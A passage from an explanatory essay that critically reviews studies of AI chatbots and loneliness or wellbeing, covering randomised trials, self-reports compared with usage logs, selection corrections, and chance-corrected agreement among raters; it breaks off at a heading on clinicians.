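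At week six, app users scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings than people on the waiting list, but the gap had grown by only about 0.2 over the trial. The researchers found no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Most of the positive results had p-values between 0.02 and 0.04, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of outcomes tested (though such a correction is probably too harsh for outcomes that overlap this much). Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares.

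### Nothing, a journal or a stranger

Users have better grounds for judging immediate effects. Someone who is miserable and feels calmer twenty minutes later can reasonably credit what she did in between, since bad moods rarely lift that fast on their own.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) measured people's loneliness before and after a session with an AI companion. They compared the change with the change when people did nothing, watched YouTube videos or interacted with another person. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. In a further seven-day experiment, also with a control condition, the companion reduced loneliness throughout the week.

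The researchers also asked people to predict how the companion would affect them, and people predicted less relief than they got. So people can underestimate a chatbot's benefits as well as overestimate them, and sceptics who never try one may be missing out on some comfort.

To find out why the companion worked, De Freitas and colleagues compared it with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a simple chatbot that could do only a few tasks. How well the chatbot conversed and whether people felt heard both helped explain the relief, but feeling heard mattered more.

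But relief after a session doesn't mean that someone will be less lonely between sessions. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial by Ruo-Ning Li and four colleagues (2026), who randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to behave like a caring friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

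Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam, the chatbot, than after writing in the journal. But by the end of the study, the chatbot had done no better than the journal on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, and only the students who texted another student had become less lonely. The two self-reports don't conflict, because the first measures negative feelings after a session and the second measures loneliness.

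Because loneliness fell in the group that texted other students, the chatbot's result can't be explained simply by two weeks being too short for loneliness to change or the scale being too crude to detect a change. The trial could still have missed a small benefit from the chatbot, because with about 100 students in each group, it would usually fail to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

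It is less clear why texting a stranger helped. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so the benefit of texting a stranger didn't come from kinder messages. Students were more likely to respond in kind to a person, and Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. Part of the benefit may also have come from the prospect of making a friend, since the stranger was in the same year at the same university. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, points out that students have many chances to meet people and that a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person.

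### Ordinary life without AI

Those trials all gave people a chatbot, but Zhao and colleagues took AI away from 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services during that time, and the researchers paid participants at a rate of $40 a week for going without.

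Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). This is a small effect, a quarter of the improvement from regression to the mean in the example above. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had gone two weeks without AI would be less lonely about 53% of the time. People in the fourteen-day group also reported more frequent in-person contact (by 0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (by 0.10). They didn't report working more or less. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing.

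In 7.7% of the written answers from the fourteen-day group, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have got from AI, for instance by asking relatives for recipes. People mentioned more free time or fewer distractions in another 9.2%, and reported little or no change in their social lives in 42.3%. An average effect of this size would be hard for individuals to notice among all the other things that make one fortnight more sociable than another.

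Zhao and colleagues also tested whether increased socialising explained the fall in loneliness. People who were socialising more after one week, and people who were more satisfied with their socialising, tended to be less lonely at the end. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers assigned people to give up AI and left their socialising up to them. Someone who started dating that week, for example, would have been more sociable and less lonely whether or not they used ChatGPT.

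The effects of giving something up may also differ from the effects of having it. If you lend out your car for two weeks, you will probably ask a neighbour for a lift and enjoy the chat, but that doesn't show that owning a car has made you lonely. You might have found other ways to see your neighbours while you had it, and they might tire of giving you lifts after six months. Two weeks without AI is also a novelty, and participants were paid for it and knew when it would end. The trial left out anyone who wanted more than $40 a week to stop, so it probably left out many of the people who value AI most.

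Uneven dropout may also have distorted the comparison. In the fourteen-day group, 85.9% of people completed the main trial's final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group. The fourteen-day group could expect an $80 bonus, and the one-day group $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, giving up AI would look better than it was. If they were lonelier, some of the benefit would be hidden. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for the uneven dropout and got similar results, but reweighting can only correct for differences they had measured.

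The benefit seemed to last. Two weeks after the fourteen-day group could use AI again, it was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the other group (p = 0.02), though by then only 442 of the original 625 people were answering.

The trials in which researchers either added a chatbot or took AI away give apparently conflicting answers about loneliness:

| Trial | AI use | Comparison | Length | Loneliness |
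|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | AI companion | Watching videos | One session | Fell more with the companion |
| De Freitas and colleagues | AI companion | Interacting with a person | One session | Fell about equally |
| Li and colleagues | Supportive chatbot | One-sentence journal | Two weeks | No difference found |
| Li and colleagues | Supportive chatbot | Texting a fellow student | Two weeks | Fell only with the student |
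| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Wellbeing app | Waiting list | Six weeks | Fell slightly faster with the app |
| Zhao and colleagues | Usual AI use after one day off | No AI assistants | Two weeks | Fell slightly more without AI |

These results can all be true. A conversation with a companion chatbot may be better for a lonely person than an evening of YouTube and still be worse than two weeks of texting someone she could meet. Using ChatGPT for recipes may slightly reduce her contact with her mother even if no single conversation makes her feel lonely. Whether a chatbot makes people less lonely depends on what they would otherwise do with the time, which differs between a student in a hall of residence and a widower living alone. It also depends on the kind of chatbot and how people use it, and these trials differed in both, as well as in their comparison groups.

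### Controlling for use

The trial by Fang and colleagues shows how an analysis can lose the advantages of random assignment. Its nine groups combined three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice) with three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic). After four weeks, the researchers compared the groups on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

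In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported benefits of voice over text after controlling for daily usage time. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), summarised the trial in the same way. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint announcement by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, reported that voice was associated with better wellbeing when people used it briefly and worse outcomes when they used it for long periods each day.

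The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), has a different main result. It reports no significant effects of the format or type of conversation, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version of it they had.

Both versions cover the same people over the same four weeks. The revised abstract contains no explanation for the change, but there is a good statistical reason to prefer the new result. The randomly assigned format affected daily use, so controlling for daily use can create a difference between voice and text where none exists.

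Here is an invented case. Suppose that voice has no effect at all on loneliness, but makes everyone talk for four minutes longer per day. Half of the people in each group are having a good month and half a bad one, and people having a bad month are lonelier and also use the chatbot more:

| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Good month | 4 minutes, loneliness 40 | 8 minutes, loneliness 40 |
| Bad month | 8 minutes, loneliness 60 | 12 minutes, loneliness 60 |

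The average loneliness is 50 in both groups, so the simple comparison correctly finds no effect. Now control for use by comparing people who talked for 8 minutes. The text users among them are having a bad month and score 60, while the voice users are having a good month and score 40. Voice appears to reduce loneliness by 20 points. A regression that includes minutes of use gives the same answer. Within each group, loneliness rises by 5 points per extra minute, and voice users talk for 4 minutes more, so:

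adjusted difference = raw difference − (5 × 4) = 0 − 20 = −20

Random assignment had made the two groups alike. The adjustment went wrong because it selected people by how much they used the chatbot, so it compared different kinds of people.

It may also be that each minute of voice is better for people than a minute of text, but voice keeps them talking for longer, which is bad for them, and the two effects cancel out. The raw and adjusted differences could then look just as they do in the table. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to know everything that affects both use and loneliness, or assign the amount of use at random too. For a company deciding whether to offer voice, the raw comparison is more useful because it includes the effect of the extra minutes, which customers will get along with the voice.

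By a rough calculation, the trial would usually have detected a difference in loneliness as small as 0.1 standard deviations between voice and text. It had about 327 people per format, and starting loneliness predicted final loneliness so well that little variation was left unexplained.

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the slight fall in average loneliness may not have been caused by it. Loneliness also fell among the students who were waiting for Flourish.

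### Why heavy use isn't a treatment

Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the worse outcomes of heavy users may just mean that lonely people turn to chatbots more. Fang and colleagues checked this and found that people who were lonelier or less sociable at the start did not spend more time with the chatbot, according to a passage of the revised paper quoted in Forbes' *Emerging Research Reveals Psychosocial Twists About AI Chatbots And Human Minds*.

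That makes one alternative explanation less likely, but it can't account for things that happened during the month. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week may talk to the chatbot more and also finish the month lonelier, and a questionnaire from before the break-up can't predict either. Participants also used the chatbot for only about 5 minutes a day on average, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. It's hard to believe that a few extra minutes of ChatGPT did much damage. They seem more likely to have been a sign of something else going on.

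Following people for longer helps a little, but the apparent direction of cause and effect can still depend on the questionnaire. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted greater loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict later connection.

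In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the time people said they spent with AI each day had almost no bearing on how much their loneliness fell after they stopped. If heavy use makes people lonely, heavy users should have benefited most, so this counts somewhat against the idea that heavy use is harmful in itself. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their routines. The evidence isn't decisive, because people are often wrong about how long they spend on their devices, and such errors would hide a real pattern. Everyone in the trial also used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial can't show whether going from 2 minutes to 20 makes a difference.

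### Participants who know their group

People who go two weeks without ChatGPT for a study know they aren't using it, whereas control patients in a drug trial can take a dummy pill without knowing it. Participants who know what they are getting may feel better because they expect to, or may give the answers they think the researchers want.

The Flourish trial is the most exposed to this. The researchers told students in one group that they would be using "a free, science-based well-being app", while students in the other group got nothing new. Some of the difference between the groups could have come from that description, or from feeling that somebody was doing something for them. The researchers acknowledge that a waiting list can't rule this out. A second app that looked equally scientific but had no useful content would have been a better comparison.

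Everyone in Li's trial had a daily activity, which makes the comparison fairer, but students might still have expected more from a person than from a chatbot or a journal. The researchers had thought the chatbot might help as much as texting a fellow student, so their own expectations are unlikely to have produced the result.

De Freitas and colleagues dealt with the problem in two ways. Asking people how lonely they are before and after they use a companion makes the study's purpose rather obvious. In one experiment they therefore asked only afterwards, and the companion still appeared to reduce loneliness. In another, they told some participants that the chatbot was a person, to separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of knowing they were talking to a machine.

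Zhao and colleagues had the control group give up AI for one day partly for this reason. Both groups had agreed to stop using AI and answered the same daily questions about how many people they had seen, so neither the agreement nor the questions can explain the difference between them. But a person twelve days into a fortnight without AI knows how long she has gone without it. She may have read that technology makes people lonely, and may phone a friend because that seems to be the point of the experiment. The call might do her good, but it would result more from her beliefs about the experiment than from losing ChatGPT.

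Still, the fourteen-day group reported less loneliness and more social contact but no clear improvement in mood. People who wanted to make giving up AI look good would probably have claimed to be happier too, so this pattern is easier to explain if their answers were honest.

Expectations are less of a problem when everyone gets some version of the same product. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT by voice had little reason to expect to end up less lonely than people who typed. The same goes for the warm and cold chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Neither trial found a clear difference in loneliness or wellbeing between versions. This could be a sign that expectations account for much of what other trials find, but changing a chatbot's voice or manner is also a much smaller intervention than giving people a chatbot or taking one away.

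### Reported and recorded social life

The evidence that people socialise more without AI comes entirely from what participants reported. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, participants reported how many people they had interacted with, how long they had spent socialising and how much support they had. The researchers asked them on most days, which reduces errors of memory, but nobody checked call records or asked the participants' friends whether they had seen more of them. Fang and colleagues also relied on participants' accounts of their contact with other people, and the Flourish researchers relied on students' reports of their sense of belonging. Even the figures for how often students used Flourish came from the students, who copied them from the app's activity log into a survey.

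Zhao and colleagues did observe whether people stayed off ChatGPT. Their browser extension could read the list of recent conversations on each person's account, including those from a phone. Among people who completed the main trial, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group had no detected violations and reported none. The researchers relied on self-report for other AI assistants on other devices. Cheating would normally make the two groups more alike, so the real effect of two weeks without AI may be somewhat larger than 0.10.

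At the follow-up, the fourteen-day group reported spending less time with AI than the one-day group did, by 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 people who also shared their ChatGPT usage data, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or minutes. These records are too noisy to rule out a real drop, and they cover only ChatGPT, while people may have been thinking of all their AI use. Zhao and colleagues conclude that giving up AI lastingly changed how people perceived their use, with weaker evidence that it changed the use itself. Participants' reports of seeing more of their friends might have the same weakness, and there are no records to check them against.

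## What users say about their use and what the logs show

Chatbot companies store users' conversations, so researchers can check what people report about their chatbot use. They can't check most self-reports this way, since nobody records how often a person sees friends, for example. Users might be wrong about how much they use the chatbot, what they use it for, or how much they tell it about themselves.

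Usage logs can show how much someone uses a particular product, but only partly what they use it for, because a transcript shows what a conversation was about and not what the user wanted from it. Logs also show what the user disclosed but not how private it felt, and they contain no direct evidence about wellbeing. A man who underestimates his minutes by half and calls his evenings with a fictional girlfriend "entertainment" could still be right when he says he is lonely.

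### Time spent

Logs are more reliable than memory for counting minutes, but if someone moves half her conversations from ChatGPT to a rival, ChatGPT's logs will make it look as if she has cut down on using chatbots.

Another problem is that questionnaires about chatbot "use" often measure feelings as well. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. They measured how intensely people used chatbots with two questions about behaviour (how many chatbots, and how much time per day) and five about emotional connection and daily routine. The two parts correlated at 0.88, so the researchers averaged them into one score. Heavy users may care more about their chatbots, but people who are fond of a chatbot may also overestimate their time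 with it, and a questionnaire alone can't separate these explanations. Voncken (2025), in a Delft thesis on everyday ChatGPT use, likewise treats surveys and logs as capturing different parts of what people do.

OpenAI could link logs to survey answers on a larger scale. Besides the trial by Fang and colleagues, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* describes an automatic analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and a survey of more than 4,000 users. The heaviest users in the logs were also more likely to report signs of dependence, which isn't very surprising, since someone who talks to a chatbot for hours has good reason to say she depends on it. The logs also showed that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, so averages over all users reveal little about them. Wellbeing was self-reported, according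 to MIT Media Lab, OpenAI's partner in the project, and the logs could only check how people used ChatGPT.

### What people use it for

Zhang and colleagues measured companionship in three ways. Everyone in the survey chose their main reason for using chatbots from four options and described their relationship with their favourite chatbot in their own words. In addition, 237 people shared their chats, totalling 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages. A language model sorted the relationship descriptions and the chat summaries into categories.

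| Measure of companionship | Share of people | Link with wellbeing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose it as their main purpose | 11.8% | −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25) |
| Described the chatbot in such terms | 51.0% | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.17) |
| Shared at least one such conversation | 92.9% of the 237 | −0.27 (−0.46 to −0.09), for the proportion of sessions |

Among people who chose a purpose other than companionship, 46.8% still described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "companion". Zhang and colleagues conclude that companionship is more common than people's explicit answers suggest. That is probably right, but it doesn't mean that most people misreported their main purpose. Someone can call her tennis partner a friend and still meet him mainly to play tennis.

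The 92.9% is even less of a contradiction. People who shared chats provided about 20 sessions each on average. If one in eight of a person's sessions involved companionship, the chance of finding at least one among 20 would be 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or 93%. Almost everyone would then count as a companionship user, even though companionship would be a minor purpose for all.

The content of the sessions is better evidence. Emotional or social support came up in 80.3% of them, romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%, and dark or risky role-play in 30.7%. These rates are high for people who mostly say they are there for something else. But sessions averaged about 100 messages, so a theme could easily appear in passing, and much of the material is fiction. A woman who writes a love story with a chatbot could produce the same transcript whether she is lonely or just enjoys love stories, and people who read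 romance novels also call it entertainment.

The paper reports that 47.8% of people who didn't choose companionship as their main purpose had at least one companionship conversation, which doesn't fit the overall figure of 92.9%. For both figures to be right, about 86% of those who shared chats would have to have chosen companionship, compared with 11.8% of the whole sample. The exact size of the gap between the survey answers and the chats is therefore uncertain.

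With general-purpose chatbots, by contrast, companionship seems more common in users' reports than in the logs. A third of the British adults surveyed by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship or similar purposes in the past year. But Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found that only 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships or personal reflection came up in 1.9% of messages.

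The share of people who have emotional conversations can differ a lot from the share of conversations that are emotional, even when both figures are accurate. If a third of users had one emotional conversation in every twelve, the rest had none, and everyone talked equally often, 2.8% of all conversations would be emotional. The share also depends on how the category is defined. In a later sample of a million conversations, Anthropic counted roughly 6% as requests for personal guidance, many of which would presumably not count as emotional.

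### How much people disclose

*Tailored to you*, Google DeepMind's five-day trial of personalised chatbots, measured disclosure using both participants' ratings and their messages. The 992 participants talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, a summary of a questionnaire about their lives, or neither. After each session, participants rated how deep and intimate the conversation had been. The researchers also used a program to count the pieces of personal information in participants' messages, including opinions, feelings, experiences and facts.

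The number of disclosures and the ratings of depth and intimacy rose over the five days in all three groups. Disclosures increased by about 0.25 per session with the chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, compared with 0.16 in the control group. By the fifth day, that amounts to about one more disclosure than on the first day with memory, and 0.6 more in the control group. Ratings of depth and intimacy did not rise detectably faster with memory.

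*Tailored to you* suggests that people may have shared more with the remembering chatbot without noticing. This is plausible, since a chatbot that remembers your quarrel with your brother can make it easy to add the next episode without feeling that you are confessing anything. But the evidence is thin. The comparison of counts was exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. In comparable units, memory added 0.08 per session to counted disclosure and 0.04 to reported disclosure, each with a standard error of about 0.03. The gap of 0.04 could easily be chance, even though only one of the two results was statistically significant.

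The two measures also measure different things. A man who mentions his two brothers, his job in Leeds and his dislike of olives has made three disclosures, but he would rightly call the conversation shallow. A sentence about a miscarriage might add only one to the count. For someone worried about privacy, the count may matter more than the rating, because a company can store facts that didn't feel intimate when the user typed them.

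### Companionship and wellbeing

Companionship was associated with lower wellbeing on all three of Zhang and colleagues' measures of companionship. They measured wellbeing with six questions, about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging, and adjusted for how intensely people used chatbots and for characteristics such as age and gender. The sizes of the three coefficients aren't directly comparable, because the first two compare people who fit a label with people who don't, while the third concerns a proportion of sessions. But the agreement in direction is useful, especially since the measures sort people so differently.

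The result from the chats is particularly helpful because a user's mood on the day of the survey can't change what she typed to the chatbot three months earlier. Her mood could create a link between two survey answers, since someone feeling gloomy might both rate her life poorly and describe her chatbot as her only friend.

The more detailed results depend much more on how companionship was measured. The link between companionship and low wellbeing was stronger among intense users when the measure was people's stated main purpose (−0.31, p = 0.01). There was no sign of this with relationship descriptions (0.01), and only weak evidence with the chats (−0.13, p = 0.14). Results on who seeks companionship also varied by measure. People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main purpose, but the share of companionship sessions in the chats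 had no detectable relationship with the size of a person's circle.

Zhang and colleagues also found that more intense use was associated with higher wellbeing in the full sample, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Among people who shared their chats, the coefficient was −0.08, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.12. Since the intensity scale includes questions about feelings and pride, part of the positive association may come from people who tend to answer every question positively.

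None of these results shows what companionship does to people, since lonely people may seek it out because they are lonely.

### Who shares their chats

About a fifth of the people surveyed shared their chats. They had to install a browser extension and download files, and they received an extra $20 for doing so. They chose which conversations to share.

People who agree to share their chats may differ from people who refuse. For example, unhappy users who rely on chatbots for company might share their chats because they want someone to hear their story, while contented ones might prefer to keep theirs private. Researchers would then find a link between companionship and low wellbeing in the shared chats even if there were none among users in general.

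To address this, Zhang and colleagues used a correction named after the economist James Heckman. It starts with a model that estimates each person's chance of sharing from information about everyone, including those who refused. A second model predicts wellbeing among the people who shared, with an extra term for selection:

average wellbeing of sharers = ordinary prediction + ρ × σ × λ

Here ρ is the correlation between unmeasured influences on sharing and unmeasured influences on wellbeing, and σ is how much wellbeing varies around the ordinary prediction. λ is larger for people who were unlikely to share.

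The idea is that people who shared despite being unlikely to do so probably had some special motive. If such motives go with low wellbeing, these people will score further below the ordinary prediction than likely sharers will, and researchers can use the model to detect and remove this pattern. If ρ is −0.3, for example, sharers who had a one-in-five chance of sharing would score about 0.4σ below the prediction, compared with only about 0.1σ for those who had a four-in-five chance.

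The method assumes that the unmeasured influences follow a bell curve, and it can go badly wrong if they don't. It works much better when researchers know something that affects whether people share their chats but doesn't affect their wellbeing, such as whether their computer can run the extension. It corrects for who chose to share, but not for which conversations they left out. Romantic and dark role-play would be even more common than in the shared chats if people held back their most embarrassing conversations, and less common if they held back the dull ones.

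Companies can avoid this kind of selection in their logs because they already hold all their users' conversations. But they still need volunteers to answer questions about wellbeing, and outsiders usually can't check the companies' records.

### A year later

Following people over time can help show what came first. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up after an average of 12 months. Only 439 (37%) returned, and 108 of those had stopped using Character.AI.

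People who used chatbots intensely at the start were more likely to do so a year later, and they also used them more for companionship and disclosed more. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number whose descriptions suggested companionship rose from 173 to 217. A selection model correcting for dropout estimated ρ at 0.29 to 0.37 for later use. This suggests that the people who returned used chatbots more than their first answers predicted, so the raw figures probably overstate how well habits last.

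Early use did not directly predict later wellbeing once the researchers accounted for starting wellbeing and later use. For intensity of use, the direct coefficient was −0.03 (p = 0.51). There was an indirect link, since early use predicted later use, which was associated with lower wellbeing. For intensity, the indirect coefficient was also −0.03. An indirect coefficient is the product of its two steps, and the first step was 0.43, so the second must have been about −0.07.

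The second step, from later use to later wellbeing, is weak because the same survey measured both, and something like a break-up could have affected both. Only the first step spans two points in time, and it links earlier chatbot use to more chatbot use later.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether chatbots displace time with other people. Those who used chatbots more intensely reported less time with others in person (−0.17), and less time in person went with lower wellbeing (a coefficient of about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about −0.02 between chatbot use and wellbeing. In the abstract, they present reduced contact as the main explanation of the overall link, but the remaining direct link, at −0.06, was more than twice as large as the indirect one. The direct link was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that doesn't show it is zero. By these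 estimates, time with other people explains less than a third of the overall link. All the measures came from questionnaires completed at the same time, so people may also have spent less time with others because they were unhappy.

Folk and Dunn's twelve-month study is better suited to the question because it tested both directions. Chatbot use predicted later loneliness on their single question about isolation, but it didn't predict later connection on their broader measure. Both results may be right, since use might bring on some lonely weeks without changing how connected a person is overall. A stable measure of connection changes little in a year, so there is little change for use to predict, while answers to a single question also reflect passing loneliness. Even in this study, something that happened between surveys could have caused both the extra use and the loneliness.

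### Minutes and intentions

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) combines users' answers with the company's records. In March 2026, 2,192 Claude users rated their life satisfaction, their relationships, how capable they felt, and how well they knew themselves. In September, 624 of them answered again.

*Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) found almost no relationship between the amount of use and any of the four ratings. This held for active minutes, active days, number of conversations and time since joining, even among the heaviest users. The exception was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, whose heavier users were slightly more satisfied and felt slightly more capable.

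Anthropic uses "intentionality" to mean using AI on purpose and feeling in control of how much one uses it. Self-reported intentionality correlated with all four ratings, at 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for capability and 0.17 for life satisfaction. Most people (86%) called their use a deliberate choice, although 38% said they sometimes used AI out of habit.

These correlations are modest. If you picked two users at random, the one with the higher intentionality score would also be more satisfied with life about 55% of the time. For self-knowledge, it would be 62%.

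The near-zero correlations with minutes don't rule out an effect of use. If half of a group used AI and half didn't, a difference in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, would appear as a correlation of only 0.05. Other influences can also hide an effect. For example, people with absorbing jobs may use Claude more and be happier because of their jobs, which could hide a small harm from the use itself. Total minutes also mainly measure how much work people do with Claude, because most conversations with it aren't about personal matters. A few hours a month of talking about a divorce would barely change that total.

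### Two answers from one questionnaire

Anthropic concludes that how people approach AI tends to be more closely linked to wellbeing than how much they use it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because users reported both their intentionality and their wellbeing, while their minutes of use came from a log.

Two answers from one questionnaire can correlate even if the things they measure are unrelated. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement is in front of them. Some avoid the ends of a scale, and others like to present themselves as sensible and content. Someone in a good mood may rate both her life and her self-control generously. If such a habit affects two answers in the same direction, it makes them correlate:

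correlation from the habit alone = √(habit's share of variation in A × habit's share in B)

If a shared habit accounted for 17% of the variation in each of intentionality and life satisfaction, it would produce the observed correlation of 0.17 even if the two were unrelated. For self-knowledge it would have to account for 36%, which seems like a lot. Random error makes correlations look smaller than they are, as Spearman's formula shows, and shared habits can make them look larger, but the two effects don't reliably cancel.

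People's wish to look good probably has little effect on their answers, given Mund and colleagues' results on loneliness. Passing moods are a more plausible source of error, especially when a measure uses a single question.

Another problem is that the measures overlap in content. Self-knowledge here includes understanding one's own thoughts and decisions, and intentionality is about making deliberate decisions. Someone who believes she knows her own mind will score high on both, and she may be reporting the same belief twice. This could help explain why self-knowledge has the highest correlation and life satisfaction the lowest.

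The log has neither advantage. A user's good mood in March doesn't change the number of minutes logged, so it can't inflate the correlation between minutes and wellbeing. Anthropic could make the comparison fairer by asking people to estimate their own use and correlating those estimates with wellbeing. It could also look for signs of intentional use in the logs, or test whether intentionality in March predicts changes in wellbeing by September, which would at least remove the effect of one day's mood. The best test would randomly assign some people to a feature that helps them use AI more deliberately.

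Anthropic also wrote its own questions instead of using established scales. Faisal reports that Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, told Al Jazeera that using validated measures would have been fairly easy. Validated scales would let researchers compare Claude users with people in other studies and know more about which questions overlap. They would not remove shared response habits, which people bring to any questionnaire.

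### Feeling less capable

Among the 624 people who answered twice, average capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. It was the only one of the four ratings to change significantly. The fall was three times as large, at 0.27, among people aged 18 to 24. (凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, attributes the 0.27 to a single question about building new skills and knowledge.)

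According to 凤凰网, people whose logs showed increased use of Claude over the six months felt slightly more capable by the end, so there is little evidence that they were handing over their thinking to it. Anthropic suggests that the time of year may partly explain how capable people felt, since many young people start a course or a job in September where everyone else seems to know more. The study had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, so it can't test this. With four ratings, each tested at the usual 5% level, at least one would change significantly by chance about 19% of the time if the tests were independent.

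According to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), another Chinese report on the study, 80% of those interviewed about skills said that with AI they had got better at something or learned something new. But 69% of the new skills involved relying on AI. Someone who can now build a website with Claude's help may also feel less capable when writing the code herself. A quarter of the youngest group said that AI had made one of their skills worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. So the favourable interviews and the lower ratings don't necessarily conflict, though both are self-reports and nobody tested what people could do.

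Only 28% of the original participants answered in September. Both scores come from the same 624 people, so a change in who was averaged could not have caused the fall. But those who dropped out may have changed differently from those who stayed. People who had come to dislike Claude, or had stopped using it, would have had less reason to answer another survey about it.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pointed out this conflict of interest but said the findings matched his own observations. The company did publish the unwelcome result about young adults. The method is also a concern, because an AI conducted the interviews and Claude then rated people's attitudes to AI from what they said, classing 80% as positive. People who dislike AI are probably less willing to be interviewed by one, and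 those who do take part may be polite to it.

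## How outsiders judge conversations and how far they can be trusted

A person or program has to read and judge the conversations in usage logs before the logs can show how a chatbot affects people. An outsider might judge a single reply (is this good advice?), a whole conversation (is the user becoming dependent?) or the user (is she lonely?).

Each of these takes more context to judge than the one before. For the woman who quarrelled with her sister, a reader can reasonably begin to judge the advice from her message and the chatbot's reply. To judge whether she depends on the chatbot, the reader would want to see how often she comes back and what she does when she can't use it. To judge whether she is lonely, the reader would have to know about parts of her life that she mostly never types about, such as whether she has a friend she told about the quarrel.

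Even a single reply can be hard to judge out of context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that an ordinary-looking request may mean something different after earlier signs of distress, sometimes in a separate conversation. OpenAI therefore began giving ChatGPT short notes about earlier warning signs and trained it to use them. In the company's tests on suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations, ChatGPT's score for safe replies improved by 39%. A clinician who grades one reply from such a case without seeing the earlier chats also lacks information about those warning signs.

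### Agreement and chance

Most of these judgments can't be checked against a known correct answer, so researchers usually check whether judges agree with one another. Judges who agree may still share a mistake. But if two judges give opposite answers to the same question, either at least one is wrong or the question has no single answer.

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same answer. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental health situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. (The 2026 update has no newer figure.)

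That sounds decent, but judges can agree a lot by luck. Suppose two clinicians each approve 80% of replies completely at random. Both will approve 64% of them and both will reject 4%, so they will agree on 68% without having read a word. Chance-corrected agreement measures how far judges get beyond this:

corrected agreement = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. If clinicians approve half of all replies, chance agreement is 50%, and raw agreement of 74% becomes a score of 0.48. If they approve 80%, the same raw agreement becomes 0.19. Raw agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of replies the judges approved.

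Correcting for chance agreement can also give a low score to raters who agree on almost everything. If two clinicians read the same 100 replies and each objects to a different one, they agree on 98 but score slightly below zero.

### Clinicians

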